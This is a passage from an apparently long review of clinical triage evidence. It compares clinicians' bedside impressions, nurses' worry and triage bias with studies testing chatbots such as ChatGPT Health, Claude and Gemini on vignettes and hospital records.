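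Reassurance was more informative. Immediately after the first examination, clinicians felt intuitively that 46 of the children had an illness that would pass by itself, and 2 of those 46 had a serious bacterial infection. This is a very rough benchmark for how often an in-person clinician's reassurance is false in a group where more than a quarter of the children are seriously ill, because the study enrolled only 162 of 4,582 eligible children.

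### A glance compared with a rulebook

People with no training in triage may be able to see some of what a patient's appearance reveals. In the editorial *Triage*, Weber (2019) discusses a study by Iversen and colleagues at a Danish hospital. In late 2013, nurses there triaged adults into four color categories using a formal system that combines vital signs with the main complaint. Right afterwards, a phlebotomist or a medical student employed to draw blood looked at the patient, asked what was wrong if possible, and assigned one of the same four colors without knowing the nurse's choice.

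The study covered 6,290 visits, and 58 of the patients died within 48 hours. Patients whom the phlebotomists placed in the second most urgent group died at 17 times the rate of those they placed in the least urgent group (95% confidence interval 5 to 57). For the formal system, the same ratio was 2.2 (1.1 to 4.4). The two methods hardly agreed (unweighted kappa 0.05).

The comparison probably overstates how well the phlebotomists' glance performed against the formal system. The hospital treated patients according to the colors the nurses assigned, so early treatment may have saved some of those whom the formal system had correctly marked as urgent. Death within two days is also a narrow measure of urgency. Weber adds that the study took place at one hospital and did not check whether the phlebotomists agreed with one another.

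The nurses also had limited freedom to act on what they saw. They could raise a patient one level above what the rules prescribed, but only a physician could lower the level. The study therefore compares judgments made at a glance with a set of rules, and provides little evidence about phlebotomists and nurses themselves. Nurses seem to do well when they use their own judgment. Weber cites an earlier comparison in which nurses with no formal scale under-triaged 8.3% of patients, compared with 13.5% with the ESI and 11.2% with the Manchester scale.

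*The Copenhagen Triage Algorithm is non-inferior to a traditional triage algorithm* reports a randomised study that supports combining vital signs with a nurse's basic clinical assessment. Short-term mortality under the combined system was no worse than with the traditional algorithm, and the new triage levels predicted death better.

The Danish finding about judging patients at a glance complicates the case for clinical expertise. If someone without triage training can see that a patient is in danger, the advantage comes from being in the room, and a camera might eventually provide some of it.

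### What nurses worry about

Ward nurses watch the same patients for hours, so they can notice changes. Hospitals also calculate early warning scores from vital signs, but these miss many patients. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (2025) examined 264 such transfers, and in 38% of them the patient's last score was below 5, the study's main alarm threshold. Most of the 264 transfers were to an intermediate unit. Among the 37 patients who went to full intensive care, 22% had scores below 5.

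In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four hospital units rated their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift, and again whenever their worry changed. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. Only 169 such events occurred, about one for every 184 patient-shifts, so even a very good predictor would produce many false alarms.

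*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) collected 170 descriptions of nurses' worry from 18 studies and reduced them to 37 signs in ten groups. Some are ordinary measurements, such as falling oxygen saturation. Many others are comparisons with how the patient was before, such as looking a bit paler than yesterday, pressing the buzzer more often, or not having their normal face. One group consists only of the nurse's conviction that something is wrong, without any observable sign.

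Clinicians sometimes worried about a patient before any vital signs changed, which is the main reason to take their worry seriously. But the review did not measure how often they were right. Interviews about patients who deteriorated tend to collect the hunches that came true, and clinicians are likely to forget the patients who worried them but turned out fine.

### Which of this could reach a model

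Some of these observations would be easy to pass to software, and others would be nearly impossible. Most of the examples below come from Douw and colleagues and from Van den Bruel and colleagues. The last column lists what is technically plausible.

| What the clinician notices | Example | What might carry it to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Gray skin, a child who doesn't laugh | Photograph, video, or a question to the parent |
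| Breathing | Cannot finish a sentence | Voice call, video, oxygen sensor |
| Gait | Cannot walk unaided | Video, or a question |
| Smell | Fruity breath in a diabetic emergency | Very little in ordinary use |
| Touch | Cold, clammy skin | A thermometer for part of it, otherwise somebody's hands |
| Change over minutes | More restless than at arrival | Continuous sensors, or the same questions asked again |
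| A relative's manner | A mother more anxious than at earlier visits | Voice or video, plus a record of the earlier visits |
| Knowledge of the patient | Not acting in their normal way | Linked records for the history, but not for the face |

Clinicians can record some visual impressions, such as a patient's gait, as data. *A fast emergency department triage score* (Riedel, Espejo and colleagues, 2023) studies a score based only on mobility, mental status and oxygen saturation. Someone still has to watch the patient, but any software can then use the recorded observation. Hospitals can also record relatives' concern. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* (2026) describes the UK's Martha's Rule, which lets family members call for an urgent clinical review. The rule followed the death of a 13-year-old girl from sepsis after staff did not act on her family's concerns.

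The CONCERN project detects hospital nurses' concerns indirectly, through their documentation. As *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (2021) explains, nurses document their concerns throughout the electronic record, for example in comments beside a measurement, and colleagues rarely read them. The CONCERN software looks for documentation patterns that suggest a nurse is watching a patient more closely, and warns the rest of the team. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) combines such signals with clinical data in a model. One motive is that nurses struggle to justify a worry that the vital signs don't yet support.

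This gives software access to bedside judgment only while a nurse is there, so a hospital that used the model to replace the nurse would lose that information. The project covers patients already in hospital and does not test whether voice or video could give a chatbot the same information about someone at home.

None of these bedside studies included a language model. Van den Bruel and colleagues compared a doctor's feeling with the same doctor's considered impression, the Danish researchers compared a quick look at the patient with a set of triage rules, and the ward studies concern what vital signs miss. A language model with a full written history may be harder to outperform than any of these comparators. The studies do establish that examining a patient provides useful information, so a reviewer who does so can meet one of the conditions for improving on a model, while a clinician who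 only reads an AI-written summary does not.

### When the impression is wrong

Physicians who examine a patient can still misjudge the importance of what they find. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied physicians' decisions to test patients for heart attack. They built an algorithm to estimate each patient's risk and identified cases where physicians' decisions departed from its estimates. In these cases, the physician might have had information the algorithm lacked or might have made a mistake, so the researchers checked what happened to the patients afterwards.

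If the physicians had been right about whom to test, the low-risk patients they tested should have benefited, and the high-risk patients they left untested should have done well. The outcomes instead suggested that physicians tested some patients who didn't benefit and failed to test others who needed it. Comparing shifts led to the same conclusion. The comparison is useful because physicians on some shifts test more readily than on others, so similar patients get different treatment depending on when they arrive.

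Financial incentives cannot easily explain these results, since an incentive to test more should not also leave high-risk patients untested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer offer what they call suggestive evidence that physicians use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to features that seem typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. This fits older research on clinical judgment and does not contradict the evidence that physicians had extra information about patients with bleeding in the gut.

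The algorithm was a statistical risk model, so the result does not show that a chatbot would do better. Srirag and colleagues report a similar fault in language models, which focus too much on the main complaint and neglect other evidence.

Clinicians who see and hear a patient also notice things that should not affect urgency. Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, analysed 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments in the northeastern US for five common complaints. On the ESI, where a higher number is less urgent, the average level for chest pain was 2.55 for White patients, 2.62 for Black patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients. The gap of 0.13 between White and Hispanic patients is equivalent to moving 13 in every 100 patients to the next less urgent level. White patients were much older, which could justify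 part of this gap, but it was still 0.10 among patients under 50. Black patients also got less urgent levels than White patients for abdominal pain, falls and nausea, though not for shortness of breath.

The physicians' later work suggests that the nurses had set some of these levels too low. Chest pain visits averaged 4.32 units for Black patients and 3.55 for White patients on a billing measure of how much work a visit took. The study did not measure harm to patients, but its results are consistent with the higher rate of under-triage among Black patients in the Kaiser Permanente records.

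Patients whose main language was not English were also assigned less urgent triage levels for chest pain, abdominal pain and nausea. Joseph and colleagues suggest that details get lost because triage nurses have little time and working through an interpreter takes up much of it. These patients' visits involved more physician work, but that is harder to interpret because physicians who cannot take a good history may order extra tests to compensate.

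Under-triage can vary more by a family's preferred language than by race or ethnicity. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (2026), which covers 74,564 behavioral health visits, reports under-triage rates of 10.4% for children whose families preferred Spanish and 8.3% for those whose families preferred English. The rates by race and ethnicity were nearly identical, at 8.1% for Hispanic, 8.3% for Black and 8.5% for White children.

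A text-only model doesn't see a patient's skin or hear an accent, which might remove some of their influence on triage. But developers often train models on the triage levels nurses assigned in the past, and Joseph and colleagues warn that a system built on biased data may reinforce the bias. A nurse who reviews the system's output may well share that bias.

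## Written test cases put to chatbots

Researchers usually begin testing how chatbots triage with vignettes, which are short written patient cases. Wrong answers harm nobody, and researchers can submit the same case dozens of times with one detail changed. As in other triage studies, the results depend on the reference standard as well as the model.

### 960 answers from ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a test that began two days after the launch.

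The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. They submitted each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends had played the symptoms down, and whether something made it hard to get care. This produced 960 answers in three days. According to the study log, the underlying model was GPT-5-mini with thinking turned on.

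ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. The prompt required it to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

Three physicians on the team set the reference standard, using clinical guidelines that one of them had compiled. They worked independently and agreed closely (kappa 0.90). They accepted only one letter as correct for half of the vignettes, the "clear cases", and either of two neighboring letters for the "edge cases".

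| Correct answer (clear cases) | Answers | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. On the edge cases, 96% of its answers were acceptable.

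Some reports present the accuracies in this table as error rates. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) describes the system as most error-prone in non-urgent cases (35%) and emergencies (48%), but those are the percentages of cases it triaged correctly. The British medical news site Pulse Today correctly reports the 35% as accuracy. The mistake hardly matters for emergencies, where the true error rate was 52%, but it makes the error rate for patients who could have stayed at home look about half as large as it was.

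Most of that over-triage came from vignettes without measurements. ChatGPT Health recommended care that the physicians considered unnecessary in 95% of answers when it had only symptoms and history, and in 34% when it also had measurements. Some people would not consider all of these answers mistakes. In one of the group's four scenarios, a young adult has bright red rectal bleeding, and the reference standard counts any advice to see a doctor as an error. ChatGPT Health gave that advice in 31 of 32 answers.

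### The four vignettes behind the 52%

Only two of the clear scenarios were emergencies. One was an asthma attack, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Two scenarios in two versions and 16 variants make 64 answers, and ChatGPT Health chose C instead of D in 33 of them. During peer review the team added four textbook emergencies, which it tested on January 27:

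| Scenario | Under-triaged, with measurements | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic tear (added later) | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Of the 33 misses, 28 came from one case, a 36-year-old who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, the patient's oxygen is slightly low, they can breathe out at only 62% of their best rate, and their blood carbon dioxide is raised. The team considers this combination a sign that the patient's breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health often recognised that the attack needed prompt treatment, but its explanations repeatedly cited reassuring signs, above all that the patient was still speaking in full sentences. In some of its wrong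 answers on ketoacidosis, it named the condition correctly but still advised a visit within 24 to 48 hours.

Both conditions are emergencies because of how they may develop over the next few hours. A nurse at the bedside can watch for changes, but a single written message can only describe the patient at one moment.

The journal published several objections from the peer reviewers, along with replies by Ramaswamy and colleagues. One reviewer noted that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled the messages people send, and that someone with an emergency is more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. The researchers replied that their study was a stress test, and that ChatGPT Health is available at all hours and does not turn emergencies away. They also argued that tidy vignettes should be easier than real messages, so the chatbot's performance in real use is unlikely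 to be better. This is plausible, but they had no data on real use to support it.

Another reviewer objected that the 16 variants barely affected the answers, so the team had not really tested the model 960 times, and the researchers agreed. The same reviewer thought that, with the textbook cases included, the model handled emergencies better than the paper had first suggested. Pooling all six emergencies lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither rate measures how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in practice, because both depend on which emergencies the team chose to write about.

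In the reference standard, the physicians also accepted either C or D for suspected appendicitis, upper gut bleeding, and dangerously high potassium in a patient with kidney disease. A stricter panel might have counted some of those C answers as missed emergencies.

ChatGPT Health also had to state its confidence in each answer, which averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. This gap disappeared when the researchers compared answers to the same vignette. A clinic therefore could not have used these scores to decide which cases to pass to a clinician.

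According to Pulse Today, an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The spokesperson added that the company continuously updates the model.

### When someone plays the symptoms down

In half the variants, the patient mentions that family or friends think the symptoms are nothing serious. Among edge cases, ChatGPT Health deviated from its baseline recommendation in 8 of 240 answers without this remark and in 32 of 240 with it. The reported odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

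The recommendation changed four times as often, not 12 times as often, and the raw odds ratio is about 4.5. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between scenarios. It includes changes in both directions, although the Epocrates summary implies a shift toward less urgent care. Of the 40 changed recommendations, 21 were less urgent. Since these were edge cases, many of the changes were between two answers that the physicians considered acceptable. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (15 of 112 answers) than without it (20 of 112), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

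Results from a different model are stronger evidence that playing symptoms down can be dangerous. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 the original prompts for the two emergencies, in the versions without measurements. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus recommended it for ketoacidosis in all 8 variants without the remark playing symptoms down, but in only 1 of 8 with it. For asthma, it recommended emergency care in 5 of 8 variants without the remark and 2 of 8 with it.

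These are only two vignettes, but the patient's symptoms were the same in both conditions, so the contrast for ketoacidosis is hard to dismiss. This weakness differs from the overreliance on the main complaint that Srirag and colleagues describe, because here someone else's opinion influences the model. A relative's opinion might sway a physician too, but neither study gave clinicians the vignettes with and without the remark, so we can't tell whether it would sway physicians or models more.

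### Crisis messages that appeared unpredictably

ChatGPT can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the US suicide and crisis line. One of the original scenarios described a patient who was thinking about suicide and had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none when it also included normal laboratory results.

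A reviewer asked for more cases, so the team tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, for a total of 224 answers. The banner appeared in 41 of them, and ten of the 14 vignettes never triggered it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues call the pattern inverted because the banner appeared more often when patients had no method in mind. The difference was small: among answers to patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 when the patient had a method and 23 of 96 when the patient did not. All 23 came from a single scenario. "Erratic" describes the results better than "inverted", though an erratic safeguard is still a problem. The triage advice was much more reliable, with only 1 under-triage in 64 answers to the clear psychiatric cases.

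### The same cases in four formats

Real users don't usually ask for a single letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the required format affected the results, using the baseline variant of all 60 original vignettes. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, so they used six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

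The team separately varied the wording of the messages and the format of the replies. Each message used either the original wording or a version with the same facts, rewritten to sound like a patient. The team asked for either a letter or an ordinary written reply. A physician checked every rewritten message, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. Two language models then converted the written replies into letters.

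| | Model gives a letter | Model replies in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% acceptable; 17% under-triage on the four emergency vignettes | 80.6% acceptable; 35% under-triage |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% acceptable; 21% under-triage | 78.7% acceptable; 50% under-triage |

With the exact original prompt, the six models did about as well overall as ChatGPT Health, which gave acceptable answers to 80.0% of the same vignettes. But their under-triage rate on the four emergency vignettes ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format. The two formats in the bottom row used the same patient message and differed only in how the models had to answer.

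The 50% under-triage rate is less alarming than it looks, because every prose answer counted as under-triage was scored C ("within 24 to 48 hours"). When the ketoacidosis case came without measurements, a typical reply said that this looked like ketoacidosis, that the patient should check their glucose and ketones immediately and be seen that day, and that they should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The four-letter scale has no option for "today", so the scoring models rounded this advice down to C.

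Of the prose answers to cases in the patient's wording, 60% made going to the emergency department conditional on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider such answers a reasonable first step in a conversation because, in real use, the patient could reply. Trials with members of the public would be needed to show whether worried people follow a plan with several conditions.

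The experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from scoring, because each format produced a new answer and a model may give different advice when it has to choose a letter. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

The replication also does not show that the prompt format caused all of ChatGPT Health's errors. With the original prompt, all six models correctly chose D every time for the asthma patient with measurements. ChatGPT Health chose C for that patient in its baseline answer and in 13 of 16 variants overall. Because the format was identical, it cannot explain this difference, which more likely comes from the model itself or from how OpenAI had set up the product in January 2026.

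### Why asthma gave opposite results

Before the 60-vignette replication, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran a smaller study with 17 scenarios of their own. It included a separately written asthma attack, which they submitted 25 times to each of five models in each format:

| Model | Recommended emergency care, letter required | Recommended emergency care, prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
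| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models reliably sent the patient to the emergency department when they answered in their own words, but usually chose a less urgent option when they had to answer with a letter. Across all 17 scenarios, accuracy was 70.1% with natural messages and prose answers and 63.6% with the exam-style prompt. An early version of the paper concluded that format, rather than capability, drives triage failure.

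In the 60-vignette study, the models did slightly worse when they answered natural messages in prose than when they were given the original prompt. For the original asthma patient without measurements, they chose D, immediate emergency care, in 4 of 12 answers to the exact prompt, but never recommended it when they answered the patient's wording in prose. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have since withdrawn the general claim that natural conversation improves triage and given the paper a more cautious title.

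They give three reasons for the reversal. The smaller study used different cases, and its ketoacidosis patient, for example, was much more obviously ill. It also changed several things at once, including the background instructions to the model, the wording and sometimes the amount of information. Finally, someone has to convert the model's prose into a letter. This is easy when a model writes "go to the emergency department", but "be seen within hours, at urgent care or the emergency department", which the models typically wrote for the original asthma patient, falls between C and D.

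Physicians disagree about the correct answer for that patient. Three chose D, which the original team kept as the only acceptable answer even after removing the measurements from the message. A fourth, who audited a sample of the replication's answers, considered C appropriate and the advice safe. That physician was one of the paper's authors and reviewed only 24 answers, so this doesn't settle the matter. A large part of the 52% depends on which answer is right.

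### Newer models, with fewer restrictions

Two later studies let models answer freely and had specialists sort the answers by urgency. Both found that newer models still miss emergencies, though the miss rate depended heavily on the cases and the model.

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three chatbots 150 questions about lungs and breathing in July 2026. A hundred came from public inquiries by real patients. The researchers deliberately included 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, far more than a chatbot would normally receive.

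| Model | Emergencies under-triaged | Of these, severely |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 (16%) | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 (22%) | 5 |

This study used a five-level scale with a separate level for same-day care. Under its definitions, the misses that were not severe must have been recommendations to see a clinician that same day. These were 3 of ChatGPT's 4 misses, 5 of Gemini's 8 and 6 of Grok's 11. The other misses delayed care for longer, which cannot be explained by the lack of a same-day option because the scale included one.

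The paper's counts don't quite add up, so the percentages warrant some caution. ChatGPT gave 42 acceptable and 4 under-triaged answers to the 50 emergency questions. The remaining 4 should lack a clear recommendation, since an emergency can't be over-triaged, but the paper reports only 2 such answers across all 150 questions. The counts for the other two models have similar gaps.

The researchers asked every question twice, in separate conversations about ten days apart. ChatGPT's two answers would have led the patient to do the same thing for 94% of questions, compared with 89% for Gemini and 85% for Grok. Undetected updates to the products may explain some of the differences between the first and second answers, but two people with the same symptoms could still receive different advice.

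*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in Chinese on August 15, 2026. The researchers submitted 50 vignettes to each model three times. Half of the vignettes described patients who needed the emergency department immediately, so each model gave 75 answers to emergency cases. DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX, GPT-5.6 Sol and the health assistant Ant Afu recognised the emergency in all 75, while Kimi 3.0 missed it in one and Claude Opus 4.8 in five.

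The models correctly kept 96% to 100% of the non-urgent cases out of the emergency department, so they could not have achieved the earlier result by sending everyone to hospital. They were less reliable at deciding whether those patients needed a clinic visit. When patients could stay at home, the models recognised this in 52% to 88% of answers.

One of the cases Claude missed involved a 58-year-old man with diabetes who had numbness and swelling between the genitals and the anus, a slight fever, and no improvement with an ointment. This could be Fournier gangrene, a fast-moving infection that destroys tissue and needs urgent surgery. Claude attributed the numbness partly to nerve damage from diabetes and recommended a clinic visit "today or tomorrow". It advised emergency care only if the fever passed 38.5 °C, the swelling spread or the pain became severe. Both urologists who assessed the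 answer thought it relied too heavily on pain and fever and could falsely reassure the patient.

Like the ketoacidosis replies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues defended, Claude's reply recommended prompt care and listed reasons to go to the emergency department sooner. But the ketoacidosis replies told the patient to check the measurement that mattered, while Claude's conditions for going sooner could have kept a dangerously ill man at home. A clinician reviewing such an answer needs to check these conditions as well as the recommended level of urgency.

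An answer can give the correct triage level and still include unsafe advice, which a reviewer who saw only the triage level would miss. For a man whose foreskin had been trapped behind the head of his penis for four hours, Kimi and DeepSeek correctly recommended emergency care. They also told him in detail how to squeeze the swelling and push the foreskin back into place himself, which both urologists considered unsafe because failed attempts could delay treatment. The urologists found dangerous errors in 28 of the 900 answers in the study.

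### How much the wording matters

People describe the same illness in very different ways. In their 17-scenario study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote the asthma case as a structured summary, as a realistic patient's message and as a very short message. Each model had to answer with a letter, five times for each version:

| Emergency care recommended | Structured summary | Realistic message | Short message |
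|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

All five models recommended emergency care when given the message with the least information, possibly because it left out the reassuring details. Claude Opus was right every time on the structured summary and wrong every time on the realistic message, while GPT-5.2 did nearly the reverse. The structured summary also came with different background instructions from the other two versions, so wording may not explain the whole effect.

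Background instructions alone can make a large difference. In a single run on the 60 vignettes, the researchers told models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see the patient. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant gave acceptable answers to 90.0% of the vignettes, compared with 86.7% when it simply gave a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. A clinic that tested one model with one set of instructions would learn little about how another model would behave with the same instructions.

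Changes unrelated to the illness can also affect treatment recommendations. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how models and clinicians respond when researchers change the patient's gender or the writing style but keep the clinical content the same. The models changed their treatment recommendations more often than the clinicians did.

This is some of the most useful evidence for physicians in the vignette literature, because it needs no reference standard. If a recommendation changes when only the writing style does, at least one of the two answers is poorly justified, whatever the correct answer is. The result concerns treatment recommendations and models from 2025 or earlier, so it may not apply to triage by current models. A clinician can also give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency does not establish accuracy.

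### When physicians write the answers

No clinicians took the ChatGPT Health, respiratory or urology tests. Physicians only supplied the correct answers, so there is no way to compare the under-triage rates of 8% and 52% with how often a physician outside the panel would have under-triaged emergencies from the same text.

Physicians would probably fail some of the test cases too. In the audit of the replication, a physician judged what advice would be appropriate in 15 disputed cases, and the answer fell within the original study's acceptable range in only 6. The researchers had selected these cases because of earlier disagreement, so 6 out of 15 is not a fair test score. It does suggest that an experienced physician could fail quite a few of the items that the models failed.

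Vignettes also give the model information that a clinician would normally have to collect. In the message with measurements, the asthma patient reports not using the extra muscles in the neck and chest to breathe. A clinician learns this by looking at the patient, and many people at home would not know to check. The vignette tests how well the model weighs facts someone else has gathered, which is the task at which experts rarely beat Meehl's formulas.

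Vignettes are better for comparing a model with itself than for comparing it with a physician. When Claude Opus stops recommending emergency care because a relative is unconcerned, the vignette has revealed a specific fault that developers can work on and reviewers can watch for. Comparing models with physicians requires giving both the same messages and scoring their answers the same way. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) does this for messages in which researchers have removed the patient's gender or made the tone more colorful, scoring clinicians alongside GPT-4o and four other models. It builds on work by Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) on how real messages vary. This design still compares physicians and models only on how they assess written messages.

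## Tests on hospital records and on conversations revealed step by step

Researchers can use hospital records to give a model and a physician the same text about a real patient, which the main vignette tests did not do. The model did better than the physicians in the best-known comparison of this kind.

### Second opinions on 76 emergency patients

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared two internal medicine physicians with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024. They used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and the physicians read the same extracts from each patient's record at three points and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told which came from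 a model, and they could rarely tell.

| Right or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

After triage, o1's list included the right diagnosis for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the physicians. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission, when much more information was available.

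The reference standard is unusually good. Two physicians settled each final diagnosis by reading the patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). A physician's first impression was therefore not automatically counted as correct. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, stresses that the model works with the messy data of a real emergency department.

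That is a fair claim about diagnosis, but triage is a different task, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge. A nurse can rightly rush a man with crushing chest pain to a bed without knowing whether he has a heart attack or a torn aorta. Conversely, ChatGPT Health sometimes identified diabetic ketoacidosis correctly but still advised a visit within 24 to 48 hours. The Boston sample also can't be used to measure over-triage, because the hospital admitted every patient in it.

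Another experiment in the paper is closer to triage. Given only the opening information from 18 teaching cases, o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses a physician must not miss. It did not do significantly better than attending or resident physicians, but a test with only 18 cases could easily fail to detect a real difference.

The first row of the table describes the moment just after triage. By then, a nurse had taken the vital signs, written a note, entered a presumptive diagnosis and assigned an urgency level. The model and the two physicians all received this information, which makes the comparison between them fair. But none of them had to work out from a patient's own account how urgent the problem was.

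The physicians also could not see or question the patient, as they normally would, and they were internists rather than emergency specialists. The study shows that o1 interpreted written records better than these two physicians did. It did not test whether o1 would outperform a physician at the bedside.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield also points out that the study does not analyse where or for whom the model fails. The model's errors might be concentrated among older patients, people who don't speak English or people with unusual symptoms. A hospital would need this information to decide which patients a physician should review.

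### Agreement with physicians in Thessaloniki and Istanbul

In other studies, models assign the triage level itself. Nedos and colleagues gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients whom emergency physicians in Thessaloniki had triaged between June 2024 and July 2025. The models received each patient's age, symptoms and any vital signs the physician had recorded, all in English. One of the models was GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so the tests can't have finished before then.

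DeepSeek v3.1 had the highest weighted kappa with the physicians (0.467), just ahead of Gemini 2.5 (0.465). Claude Sonnet 4 followed with 0.402, and the others ranged from 0.304 for Qwen 3 down to 0.176 for GPT-5 Instant. The best accuracy was 61.7%. (The paper's abstract puts Claude level with DeepSeek at about 0.467, which its results section contradicts.)

A kappa of 0.467 is near the bottom of the range of 0.46 to 0.91 that other studies have found for agreement between people using the ESI. We can't tell how much worse the models did than a human would have in Thessaloniki, because the study does not report how well two of its physicians would have agreed about the same patients. The physicians also saw the patients, while the models had only what the physicians wrote down.

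The models were better at recognising which part of the body was affected than how severe the problem was. They had to choose a clinic for each patient as well as a triage level. The researchers scored the clinic choices with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses a clinic's patients or sends it the wrong ones. Claude scored 0.872 for ophthalmology but only 0.185 for the shock room, where the sickest patients go.

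The researchers also excluded unusable answers, such as those naming a clinic that doesn't exist. These made up 2.1% to 9.6% of answers, depending on the model. An unusable answer would also be a failure in a working emergency department, so the reported agreement slightly overstates the models' performance.

The Istanbul study *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* also tested ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3, in March and April 2025, on the 1,505 children whose nurse and physician levels appear in the table near the start. A pediatric specialist triaged each child shortly after the nurse, without knowing the nurse's level. The physicians put 129 children at level 2, the most urgent level they assigned.

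| | Same level as the physician | Level 2 children recognised | Other children wrongly rated as level 2 or more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 53.1% | 48 of 129 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 76.1% | 107 of 129 | 27 |
| Grok 3 | 47.0% | 126 of 129 | 213 |

Grok had the lowest overall agreement. It missed the fewest urgent children but raised 213 false alarms. ChatGPT recognised more than twice as many urgent children as the nurses did, with 27 false alarms.

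This result weighs against the view that seeing a patient gives a clinician a decisive advantage. The nurses saw the children, while ChatGPT got only a few lines with each child's age, sex, complaint, chronic diseases and vital signs. Hospital staff had collected those facts, so the model didn't have to find them, but by the physicians' standard it made better use of them than the nurses did.

ChatGPT recognised 30 of the 37 urgent children who had a chronic disease, while nurses recognised 22 (59.5%). The abstract emphasises the nurses' superior performance with chronically ill children as a reason to keep them involved, but that performance was superior only to their own with other urgent children, of whom they recognised 28.3%.

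### Whose answer is right

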